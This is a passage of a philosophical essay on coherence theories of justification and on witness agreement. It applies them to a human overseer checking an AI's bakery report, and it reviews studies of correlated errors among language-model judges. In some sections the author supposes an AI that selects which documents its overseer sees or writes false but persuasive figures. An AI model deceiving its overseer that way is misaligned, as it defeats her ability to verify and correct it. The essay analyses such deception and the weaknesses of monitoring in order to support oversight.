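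Paul Thagard's theory gives observation an explicit place and turns the choice between claims into a calculation. Two claims that fit together, usually because one explains the other, have a positive constraint between them. A person satisfies it by accepting both or by rejecting both. Two claims that conflict have a negative constraint, which she satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Her task is to sort the claims so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Suppose the bakery's owner is considering four claims about August:

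- **Deposits:** the bakery banked less money than in July.
- **Flour:** it used less flour than in July.
- **Slump:** it sold less bread than in July.
- **Theft:** it sold as much bread as in July, but someone stole cash from the till.

The owner has observed the first two. A slump would explain both, which gives two positive constraints. Theft would explain the deposits, which gives a third positive constraint, but it conflicts with the flour and the slump, which gives two negative constraints. There are sixteen ways to sort the four claims, and none satisfies all five constraints. The table shows the four best and the option of accepting everything. The last column adds a point for each observation that the owner accepts.

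| Claims accepted | Constraints satisfied | Score with observation points |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits, flour, slump | 4 | 6 |
| Flour, slump | 4 | 5 |
| Deposits, theft | 4 | 5 |
| Theft only | 4 | 4 |
| All four | 3 | 5 |

Without the extra points, the owner could believe in the theft, reject both of his own observations, and score as well as someone who accepted them. Rejecting two claims together satisfies a positive constraint just as well as accepting them together, so reversing every verdict never changes the number of constraints satisfied. Every way of sorting the claims therefore has an opposite that is equally good, which is a small-scale version of the alternative-systems objection. The extra points break the tie. They are a simple version of Thagard's principle of data priority, which gives claims about the results of observation a degree of acceptability on their own.

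Susan Haack compares empirical knowledge to a crossword, where the clues correspond to experience and the entries already filled in to other beliefs. *Reply to BonJour* (Haack, 1997) lists three things that determine how justified a belief is: how strongly the evidence favours it, how secure the supporting beliefs are independently of the belief in question, and how much of the relevant evidence the person has. A solver judges an entry in much the same way, by asking whether it fits the clue and the entries that cross it, whether she has good reason to trust those crossing entries, and how much of the grid she has completed. If she wrote in 4 down only because 7 across seemed to require it, 4 down can't confirm 7 across. Haack calls her theory foundherentism and presents it as an alternative to both foundationalism and coherentism.

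### Is this weak foundationalism under another name?

Lewis was certainly a weak foundationalist, since he required each report to have some credibility before coherence could add to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia classifies Thagard's theory the same way because of its data principle. Rescher's truth-candidates look similar, since each has something in its favour before anyone compares it with the others.

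BonJour rejected the foundationalist label in 1985 on the ground that the spontaneous beliefs in his theory have no credibility apart from the argument about their reliability. Michael Williams, whom Hauptli quotes, thought that BonJour still had foundations, but at the top of the system. A coherentist uses his criteria of coherence to decide which beliefs about the world to accept, but he doesn't test the criteria in the same way. BonJour's Observation Requirement is one of these fixed points. He held that people can know without experience that it is necessary, and his account of such knowledge was openly foundationalist.

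Haack also rejects the label. In her view, a foundationalist must pick out a class of basic beliefs that support the others without receiving support from them. A foundationalist who admits that the other beliefs can strengthen the basic ones has, she thinks, no good reason to ignore those others when working out how credible the basic beliefs were to start with. BonJour doubted that the question of whether the best theory is foundationalist or foundherentist was clearly defined. He may be right that the answer matters little, since he and Haack both thought that experience has to contribute something and that beliefs support one another.

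Some philosophers still defend coherentism under its own name. Ted Poston, for example, published a book defending explanatory coherentism in 2014. On such theories, hypotheses are justified because they explain the data, and the data are justified because the hypotheses explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2003 entry contains a reply that these philosophers could use against the charge of foundationalism. A foundationalist holds that the experience of rain gives at least some support by itself to the belief that it is raining. A coherentist can say instead that the belief has no support without the experience, but that the experience gives it none without the rest of the belief system. Similarly, a cheque is worthless without a signature, but a signature on a blank sheet of paper is worth nothing.

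That difference is enough to justify keeping the name, but the coherentist has given up a good deal. Two people with the same beliefs may now differ in what they are justified in believing, because one has had the right experiences and the other has not. Coherence among beliefs is no longer sufficient for justification, so this version of the theory offers no support to an overseer who has only the report.

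### Who chooses what the overseer sees

In one sense an AI's report is an observation. The overseer sees the words "rye bread, £7,000" without inferring them, and she has every reason to believe they are on the page. But to reach a conclusion about rye bread, she needs a counterpart of BonJour's third premise, that what this system writes in these conditions is very likely to be true. She is trying to find out whether that is so, and she can't learn it from an assurance in the report. Haack's two readings also apply to the report. A note in it that someone rang the bank to confirm the balance meets only the first.

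Time doesn't solve the problem if the AI controls what the overseer sees. Suppose she receives a coherent report every month for five years, along with new documents that the AI has selected. By BonJour's argument, the best explanation of this continued coherence is that the reports are true. But his case against the demon depended on the claim that few demons would want their victim to have a coherent picture. A preference for coherence would be no surprise in an AI whose developers had rewarded it for reports that reviewers approve. She therefore can't treat it as a remote possibility that the reports are coherent only because the AI prefers coherence, and another five years of documents selected in the same way would do little to rule this out.

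She needs input that neither she nor the AI can settle in advance. If she keeps ringing customers until one confirms the figure, she has chosen the answer herself. If the AI chooses what she sees, even genuine documents can mislead her. Suppose that customers have paid only six of ten invoices, but the report lists all ten as paid. The AI can show her three of the paid ones every time. If she draws three at random instead, there is only a one in six chance that all three will be paid.

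## Does having beliefs at all guarantee contact with the world?

BonJour looked for a way to bring input from the world into a coherent system of beliefs. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" that anyone who has beliefs is already in contact with the world. He wrote the paper in 1981 and reprinted it with later comments in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

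Davidson accepted that sentences can form any number of coherent but false systems. His theory, however, applies only to beliefs, meaning sentences that someone understands and holds true. He claimed that most of a person's beliefs must be true, so any belief that fits with the rest can be presumed true.

### Reasons and causes

Davidson agreed with other coherentists that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. Suppose a woman has the sensation of seeing a green light flash and believes that one is flashing. An onlooker who knows about her sensation can treat it as evidence, but the woman herself can do so only if she believes that she has it, and then she is relying on another belief. If she believed that she didn't have the sensation, it is hard to see how it could still justify her belief about the light. Davidson concluded that sensations cause beliefs but don't justify them.

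Davidson thought that a sensation could not stand in a logical relation to a belief, because a sensation doesn't represent anything as being so. Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, replies that a visual experience may represent an object as square. If it does, it has the same content as the belief that the object is square, so the two are logically related. This casts doubt on Davidson's premise, but his argument that most beliefs are true doesn't depend on it.

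The premise does explain why Davidson wanted such an argument. If only beliefs can justify beliefs, nobody can test all their beliefs at once against something other than beliefs. He therefore needed a reason other than further evidence to think that most of our beliefs are true. He looked for it in what it takes to have a belief.

### Charity and the omniscient interpreter

An interpreter working with a language nobody has translated might notice that a man accepts the sentence "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and rejects it at other times. His acceptance depends on what the sentence means and on what he believes, and she knows neither. It might mean that there is a rabbit, in which case he is right, or that there is a crocodile, in which case he takes rabbits for crocodiles.

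She chooses between these by the principle of charity, assuming that he is mostly right by her own standards. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) describes this as "holding belief constant and then solving the meaning". She takes "gavagai" to be about rabbits because rabbits regularly cause him to accept it. She can still find him wrong about particular things, as when he reaches for a wax apple. But if she supposed that he was wrong about nearly everything, she would have no grounds for saying what his words were about. *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters* (Reynolds 1993) gives the example of a man with strange ideas about what clouds are made of. His beliefs can still be about clouds, but they hardly would be if he also denied that clouds are up in the sky and bring rain.

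Davidson's argument can now go in steps:

1. A fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes.
2. To understand him, she has to find him mostly right by her own standards.
3. An interpreter who knew everything about the world would therefore find him mostly right too.
4. Her standards are correct, so most of his beliefs are true.

The argument uses an omniscient interpreter because an ordinary one might share the speaker's mistakes. Barry Stroud distinguished the claim that no interpreter could find a speaker massively wrong from the claim that no speaker could be massively wrong. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, agrees that the first claim doesn't imply the second, but thinks only the second would answer a sceptic.

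Foley and Fumerton (1985), in *Davidson's theism?*, objected that the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. As Reynolds reports their argument, Davidson relies on a claim about what an omniscient interpreter would believe if there were one. But a world that contained such a being might be very different from ours, so the claim could be true even if most of the speaker's actual beliefs were false. Similarly, if a strict auditor worked at the bakery, she might find the books in order only because people keep better books when an auditor is around.

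Reynolds repairs the argument by comparing our world with a copy that differs only in what is needed to include the interpreter. The speaker has the same surroundings and history in both, so if most of his beliefs are true in the copy, they are true here too. This seems to answer Foley and Fumerton, but it leaves open whether someone who knew everything would need charity at all, since she could also examine the speaker's brain. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009), another defence of the argument, attributes the argument's implausibility to the same issue, Davidson's suggestion that she would use the methods of a fallible human.

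### Two speakers and a rabbit

Davidson dropped the omniscient interpreter 22 years after he introduced her, and wrote that he regretted such "sorties into science fiction". Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, thinks a second argument was more important. It concerns the causes of belief, and Davidson developed it under the name of triangulation.

A belief about a rabbit has many causes, including the rabbit, the light it reflects, the stimulation of the eye and activity in the brain. Davidson thought that nothing about a creature on its own could settle which of these the belief is about. When a second creature reacts to the same rabbit, and each also reacts to the other's reactions, the rabbit is the cause they share. The two creatures and the rabbit form the triangle. This arrangement also makes error possible, because each creature comes to expect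 a rabbit when the other reacts, and sometimes there isn't one. Animals without thoughts can be in this situation too, so Davidson added that the two must be able to talk to each other.

If this is how beliefs get their content, someone who has beliefs must have dealt with other people and objects they share, and her simplest beliefs must mostly be true of those objects. Sosa doubts that this history is necessary, because a person might be born with a disposition to say "fire" when there is a fire, and so understand the word without ever having encountered one. In reply to another critic, Davidson allowed that his argument depended partly on what people are actually like. Brons observes that Davidson tended to retreat to weaker versions of triangulation when criticized.

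By 1987 Davidson also regretted calling his view a coherence theory. He now equated coherence with consistency, and said his important claim was that beliefs are by nature mostly true. In 2001 he wrote that there was no paper he would more like to rewrite than "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge". It had given readers the impression that experience plays no part in our beliefs about the world. He thought that when someone sees that it is snowing, the falling snow causes her belief through her senses.

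In the original paper, Davidson also held that a person has only to reflect on what a belief is to see that most of her basic beliefs are true. He later called this a mistake, because it seemed to grant knowledge only to people with the right philosophy. He came to say that people are justified in trusting their perceptual beliefs, and that the underlying source of this justification is not itself a reason. Sosa asks whether this is a form of reliabilism, roughly the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a source that usually produces true ones. Brons classifies the theory as a hybrid of coherentism and foundationalism. Either way, Davidson's case that beliefs are mostly true depends much more on what causes them than on their coherence.

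### The new vat and the old one

Sosa imagines that demonic controllers take over a woman's brain while she sleeps and feed it false experiences from then on. Her words got their meanings from years of real rain and real rabbits, so when she seems to see rain the next morning, she falsely believes that it is raining. Most of her other beliefs, such as that rain is wet, are still true. Davidson can accept all this, because he said that any particular set of beliefs about the world might be false, but the false beliefs here are all the ones she has about what is going on around her.

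Davidson could reply that each of these beliefs still has a presumption in its favour. Sosa objects that the astrologer's beliefs would have one too, so we would still need to know what makes the astronomer's better. This is slightly unfair, since Davidson's presumption gets stronger the more a belief fits with other beliefs, and the astronomer's beliefs probably have the stronger presumption. But the same is probably true of the woman in the vat, whose false beliefs about the morning fit perfectly with everything she remembers.

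If a brain has always been in a vat, an interpreter who follows Davidson would take its beliefs to be about whatever regularly causes them, which is the computer's electronic states, and would find them mostly true. In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell complains that coherentism makes our thinking "a frictionless spinning in a void", and he does not find this answer reassuring. The interpreter can switch the subject of the beliefs from dogs to electronic states while everything seems the same to the believer. She keeps her true beliefs, but she seems to understand what they are about much less well than she thought. McDowell holds that experience already involves concepts, so what a person sees can be a reason for what she believes.

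Byrne offers Davidson two replies, either of which would meet McDowell's complaint. Davidson could say that how an experience feels depends on what it represents. On this view, the experiences of a brain in a vat represent electronic states, so things seem different to it than they do to us. Or he could say that nobody can interpret a brain in a vat, and that it therefore has no beliefs or experiences. Byrne thinks the second reply fits well with Davidson's other writings. The first implies that two identical brains could have very different experiences because of what is outside them, which many people will find hard to accept.

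### True beliefs and false reports

Davidson might not have credited the bakery's AI with beliefs, since he described them as states of people with intentions, desires and sense organs. Even if the AI has beliefs and most of them are true, as one might expect of a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, the overseer still learns very little about rye bread. Davidson saw no useful way to count beliefs, but if the AI had 100,000 and was wrong about all eight sales figures, 99.992 per cent of its beliefs could still be true.

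The figures in the report may not be what the AI believes, either. Davidson's argument is about sentences that a speaker holds true, and a report can contain sentences that its author chose because they would persuade. He did say that a speaker who wants to be understood cannot systematically deceive people about which sentences he holds true. That is plausible when the interpreter is still working out what "gavagai" means. But the overseer already knows English, so she will understand "rye bread, £7,000" even if it is a lie. The AI's true beliefs may even help it deceive her, because it can use them to avoid contradicting what she knows.

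Charity could also mislead the overseer if she used it to decide whether to accept the report. Suppose the AI marks an invoice as "paid" whenever the bakery has sent it, whether or not any money has arrived. Someone interpreting the AI from scratch might reasonably conclude that "paid" is its word for "sent". Every entry would then be true, but only because the interpreter had changed what the entries were about, as with the brain in the old vat. The overseer wants to know whether the customers paid, and entries read this way don't show that.

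Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, turns Davidson's ideas into advice for statisticians. A statistician's degrees of belief are coherent, in Sumpter's sense, if they obey the laws of probability. Coherent beliefs can still differ widely. Suppose two football fans are estimating how often their team's shots go in. One starts out as if she had already seen 10 goals from 100 shots, and the other as if he had seen 90. They then watch 20 shots together and see two goals. She now gives the next shot a 12/120, or 10 per cent, chance of going in, and he gives it a 92/120, or about 77 per cent, chance. Both have followed Bayes' theorem. Sumpter argues that the theorem only relates parts of a belief system to one another, so it can't show that the second fan's starting beliefs were wrong.

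Sumpter therefore asks for two further constraints. Charity means treating other informed people as largely right, for example by asking experts for their estimates before settling on one's own. Triangulation means tying beliefs to a world that others can also examine, for example by using scoring rates from similar matches. Either constraint would soon correct the second fan. Sumpter also imagines a woman who finds her husband's notebook of consistent calculations about shots and goals, which never mentions football. She could not learn from it what he believes about the game.

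The advice to consult experts and related data is good, but it is hard to derive from Davidson, because it asks for more than he thought necessary for having beliefs. Sumpter says that charity and triangulation hold of any belief system, "well or badly run". If so, the second fan already satisfies them, and failing to satisfy them can't be what is wrong with his estimate. The statistician George Box remarked that all models are wrong but some are useful. Sumpter proposes replacing this with "Most models are correct, that's why they are useful". He means models in serious use, which people have already tested against data and against one another's work. Nobody has yet tested the bakery's report in this way.

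Even so, the triangle is a useful picture of the overseer's position. The AI has responded to the invoices and she responds to the AI, but she has no connection to the invoices, the triangle's third corner, until she looks at one herself.

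## How much does agreement between sources prove?

An overseer who can't look at the invoices might ask a second AI system for the bakery's rye sales, and then a third. If they all answer £7,000, she will probably feel surer of the figure than if she had asked only one. Detectives and historians treat witnesses similarly. BonJour thought that such agreement could justify a belief even if none of the sources deserved any trust on its own. We can use basic probability theory to work out when he was right.

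### Lewis's witnesses

The standard example comes from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis's *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). Several rather unreliable witnesses tell the same detailed story without having spoken to one another. Each report alone gives the story little support, and the story may have been improbable to begin with. Agreement is expected if the witnesses are telling the truth, but witnesses who make something up have so many stories to choose from that several are very unlikely to choose the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a large lot several times in a row.

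Lewis still required each report to have some initial credibility, and he required the same of memories. Without that credibility, a person's memories would be like the episodes of a novel or a daydream, which can fit together perfectly without becoming more credible as fact.

BonJour drew the opposite conclusion from Lewis's own example, in a 1985 passage quoted in Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*. If the witnesses are independent, he wrote, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as "the only available explanation", even if everyone knows them to be habitual liars. He thought the same was true of cognitively spontaneous beliefs, the uninferred beliefs he relied on for input from the world. If he was right, coherence could justify those beliefs even if none of them had any justification to begin with.

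### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Let A be the claim that Smith committed a robbery, E₁ the first witness's report that he did, and E₂ the second witness's report of the same thing. P(A | E₁) is the probability of A given the first report, and ¬A means that A is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the dispute with three conditions:

- **Conditional independence:** P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A).
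- **No initial credibility:** P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
- **Support from agreement:** P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A).

Conditional independence means that once we know whether Smith is guilty, one report gives no further information about the other. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, defends this as the right notion of independence because it holds when each witness responds only to the fact she reports. Under this condition, one accusation can still make a second more likely, because if the witnesses are at all reliable, the first makes Smith's guilt more probable. The condition excludes any further link between the reports, such as a conversation between the witnesses.

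BonJour needs all three conditions to be able to hold together. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that they cannot, and Olsson later proved a more general version. For two witnesses who report the same thing, and leaving aside probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, the proof is short:

1. By Bayes' theorem, P(A | E₁) = P(A) × P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁). If the report has no initial credibility, the left side equals P(A), so P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁). It follows that P(E₁ | ¬A) = P(E₁) as well. The witness is exactly as likely to accuse Smith if he is innocent as if he is guilty. The same goes for the second witness.
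2. By conditional independence, P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A), and P(E₁, E₂ | ¬A) = P(E₁ | ¬A) × P(E₂ | ¬A). By step 1, these two products are equal.
3. The pair of reports is therefore exactly as likely if Smith is innocent as if he is guilty, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

A third or a hundredth witness of the same kind would change nothing. In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, Poston (2021) compares such a report and the fact to two flips of a fair coin, which are independent of each other.

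In Olsson's version, the witnesses can report different things that fit together, for example, that Robert has a gun and that he is a professional criminal. Each claim makes the other more probable. But if neither report has any credibility on its own and each depends only on the fact it reports, the two together don't change the probability of the combined story. This is closer to a set of accounts, where the figures for flour, wages and sales are different claims.

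### Weak witnesses and liars

The likelihood ratio of a report is how much more probable the report is if its content is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 is the same as having no initial credibility. When reports are conditionally independent, each one multiplies the odds by its ratio, so after n reports with ratio r

odds of A = prior odds of A × rⁿ.

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, so the probability that Smith is guilty starts at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A witness with a ratio of 1.5 might accuse him 30 per cent of the time if he is guilty and 20 per cent of the time if he isn't. Ten such accusations multiply the odds by about 57.7, bringing them to about 6.4 to 1.

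| Independent accusations | Probability of guilt, ratio 1 | Probability of guilt, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.997 |

So as long as the sources are conditionally independent, Lewis was right that very weak ones can add up to strong evidence and that ones with no credibility cannot.

BonJour's remark about habitual liars is closer to the truth than the proof makes it look. Suppose that each witness names the real culprit only one time in five, and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. She accuses Smith with probability 0.2 if he is guilty and 0.8/9, or about 0.089, if he is innocent, so her accusation is 2.25 times as likely if he is guilty. The probability of his guilt is only 0.2 after one accusation, but 0.997 after ten. Agreement among people who lie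 four times out of five can therefore make Smith's guilt almost certain, but only because each report has some initial credibility in Lewis's sense. On its own, each report doubles the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.2. A witness with no credibility would name the culprit one time in ten, the same rate as choosing a suspect at random.

Roche thinks this is what BonJour had in mind. On his reading, BonJour counts a report as having no credibility when it is as likely to be false as true, so that P(A | E₁) = 0.5. BonJour and Lewis would then not disagree. Roche adds that the fair test of coherentism is a situation in which we have no idea whether the source is reliable. If a witness is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who always lies, she accuses Smith with probability 0.5 if he is guilty and 0.5/9 if he is innocent. Her accusation is 9 times as likely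 if he is guilty, so it alone raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5.

Olsson replies, in a passage Roche quotes, that every report then has some credibility before anyone considers whether it coheres with the others. BonJour's theory was supposed to differ from Lewis's weak foundationalism precisely in not requiring this initial credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia also regards it as non-standard to define having no credibility as 0.5, and suggests that it may be more charitable not to read BonJour that way.

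Roche answers that a coherentist can accept initial credibility in this sense, because a belief can have it without being justified. He adapts BonJour's own example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no idea that he is. When Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, his belief makes it much more probable that the President is there. A coherentist will still call the belief unjustified, because nothing else Norman believes supports it. But Roche's answer doesn't show that agreement can support a claim when the sources have no initial credibility.

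### Two reports that count only together

Huemer's proof requires conditional independence, and witnesses can violate it even if they have never spoken to each other. Suppose again that there are ten suspects. In one case out of ten, both witnesses are honest and name the culprit. In the other nine, the culprit has bribed both of them, and each names an innocent suspect at random.

Imagine 1,000 such cases. A single witness is honest in 100 of them, so the person she names is guilty with probability 0.1, the same as before she spoke. With two witnesses, the 100 honest pairs always agree, and one in nine of the 900 bribed pairs agree by chance, which adds another 100 cases of agreement. The witnesses are right in half of these 200 cases, so their agreement raises the probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.5.

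The gain depends on the bribed witnesses choosing independently whom to accuse. If the culprit gives both the same name, all 1,000 pairs agree but only 100 are right, so the probability stays at 0.1. Even occasional coordination reduces the gain substantially. The middle column in the next table assumes that the culprit coordinates the lies in one bribed case out of ten.

| Witnesses who all name Smith | Lies never coordinated | Lies coordinated one time in ten | Lies always coordinated |
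|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

In the middle column, no number of witnesses can raise the probability above about 0.53. In 90 of the 1,000 cases, all the witnesses have received the same false name, and adding more witnesses doesn't expose these cases.

These witnesses are not conditionally independent, because either both are honest or both are dishonest. If Smith is guilty, the second witness accuses him with probability 0.1, but is certain to do so once the first has. As Olsson points out, Lewis used a weaker notion of independence, which required only that one report not make the other more probable if the claim is false. The bribed witnesses narrowly fail even this test, because if Smith is innocent, the chance that the second accuses him rises from 1/10 to 1/9 once the first has. But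 they would pass if the second bribed witness repeated the first one's lie only one time in ten, and their agreement would then raise the probability of guilt to 0.53. So even by his own definition of independence, Lewis was wrong to think that agreement can raise a claim's probability only if the reports have some initial credibility.

Huemer withdrew his argument in 2011. He explains why in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his paper of that year. The point of requiring independence was to exclude a witness who asks what the other is going to say and then repeats it. A weaker condition is enough for that:

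P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A).

That is, once the first witness has accused Smith, the second is more likely to accuse him if he is guilty than if he isn't. If the first report leaves the odds of guilt unchanged, the second multiplies them by the left side of this inequality divided by the right. For the bribed witnesses, this ratio is 1 divided by 1/9, or 9. Huemer (2007) had already derived a general condition under which two sources without individual credibility can support a claim by agreeing, in *Weak bayesian coherentism*.

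He then found a new difficulty: if neither report has any credibility by itself but the two together support A, then A also becomes more probable when neither witness asserts it. With the bribed witnesses, two reports that each name somebody other than Smith raise the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to about 0.11. This makes some sense here, because bribed witnesses never name the culprit, but a coherentist would hardly want it as a general rule.

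Huemer's solution was to change the definition of having no credibility. Under the new definition, an accusation leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does not make it too:

P(A | E₁, ¬E₂) = P(A | E₂, ¬E₁) = P(A).

The figures below satisfy both of his new conditions.

| What the witnesses do | Cases | Smith guilty | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accuse Smith | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
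| Only the first accuses him | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Only the second accuses him | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Neither accuses him | 780 | 70 | 0.09 |

Agreement now counts in favour of guilt, a lone accusation is not evidence either way, and silence counts slightly against guilt. The support from agreement follows from the new conditions if lone accusations sometimes occur, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia a critic could complain that nobody has shown that it does. A lone accusation is equally likely whether Smith is guilty or innocent, so the second witness can be more likely to join in when Smith is guilty only if joint accusations are also more common then.

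However, the first witness accuses Smith in 120 of these cases, and he is guilty in 20 of them, or one in six. Her report therefore raises the probability of his guilt from 0.10 to 0.17 before the second witness is heard. Other numbers would give the same result, because an accusation that raises the probability when the other witness joins in, and makes no difference when she doesn't, must raise it on average. That is initial credibility as Lewis understood it, and Poston likewise observes that Huemer's new conditions give up the original requirement of no credibility. Huemer could reply that the first report owes its credibility entirely to the prospect of agreement. Even so, he has rescued coherentism from the theorem by allowing the initial credibility that BonJour said was unnecessary. Huemer adds that he still doesn't find coherentism plausible.

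Agreement on details can have a similar effect to the shared honesty in the bribery example. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy 2014) shows that the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental matters. Two witnesses who accuse Smith might both mention that he dropped a green umbrella. Knowing whether Smith is guilty doesn't settle whether there was an umbrella, so even with that knowledge, the first mention of it can make the second more likely.

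Poston prefers to avoid probabilities and uses Thagard's method of counting satisfied constraints. The hypotheses that a witness is truthful and that she is misleading explain a single report equally well, and each scores 2. With several agreeing reports, truthfulness scores higher, as BonJour expected. Poston counts as evidence that the witnesses have had no observed contact with each other. But that could also be true if the culprit had bribed each of them to give the same false name. The score also doesn't measure how often agreeing sources are right, which the overseer needs to know.

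The bribery example shows that BonJour's idea is possible, so the usual slogan that coherence can't create credibility from nothing is too simple. But the support comes from the one case in ten in which the witnesses report what happened. If no pairs were honest, agreement would prove that Smith was innocent. If one pair in a hundred were honest, two accusations would lower the probability of his guilt to 0.08. No one can interpret the agreement without knowing roughly how often such witnesses are honest and how often they tell the same lie.

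### Are several AI models several witnesses?

If three AI systems have read the same false report, the overseer gains nothing by asking each of them for the rye sales, because they would be repeating a single source. Even if each has seen the original records and nobody has bribed them, they may still make the same mistake, and relying on their agreement would then be as bad as relying on a coordinated lie.

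Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard called Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60 per cent of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

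Random choice is a low standard. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who had never met would probably also agree on them more than a third of the time. Still, Lewis's reasoning about marbles depends on liars having many stories to choose from and no reason to prefer the same one, and that clearly isn't true of these models. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed.

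Accurate models are bound to agree a lot because they are often both right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

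where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than such a pair would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The questions' difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions.

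They also had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent right against 41. The preference for similar models persisted when the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that shares a model's misconception will tend to accept the resulting error as correct.

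### How many votes a panel is worth

Several researchers have expressed the overlap as an effective number of judges. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

Nine judges count as nine if there is no correlation between them and as one if the correlation is perfect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6.

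All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were right on 290 of these, or 90.9 per cent. If they had been independent judges with the same accuracy, about 68 per cent each, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. All nine were also wrong on the same 51 questions, where we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the answers that Kohli's standard counts as errors may be defensible readings. But the results were similar on a different task, comparing two answers to a prompt.

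The models in Kohli's panel, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer among the best. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each model was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges on product data for online shops, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more independent evidence than a new prompt.

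| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

If ten reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 carried no more evidence than two independent ones, they would raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 rather than to 0.87. But the effective number can't simply replace the number of reports in Lewis's calculation. Hossain and colleagues caution that it describes how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how often the majority is right. The majority verdict of their three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time. When they combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number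 rose to 3.8, but the majority was right only 91.5 per cent of the time. Someone who just wants the right answer may do better with a few good models than with a diverse crowd, but she should be careful about how much extra confidence she takes from their agreement.

Voting helps in some cases but not in others. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. Kohli's panel did about as well as its best member on the main test, and worse on two related tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the right answer could easily lose the vote.

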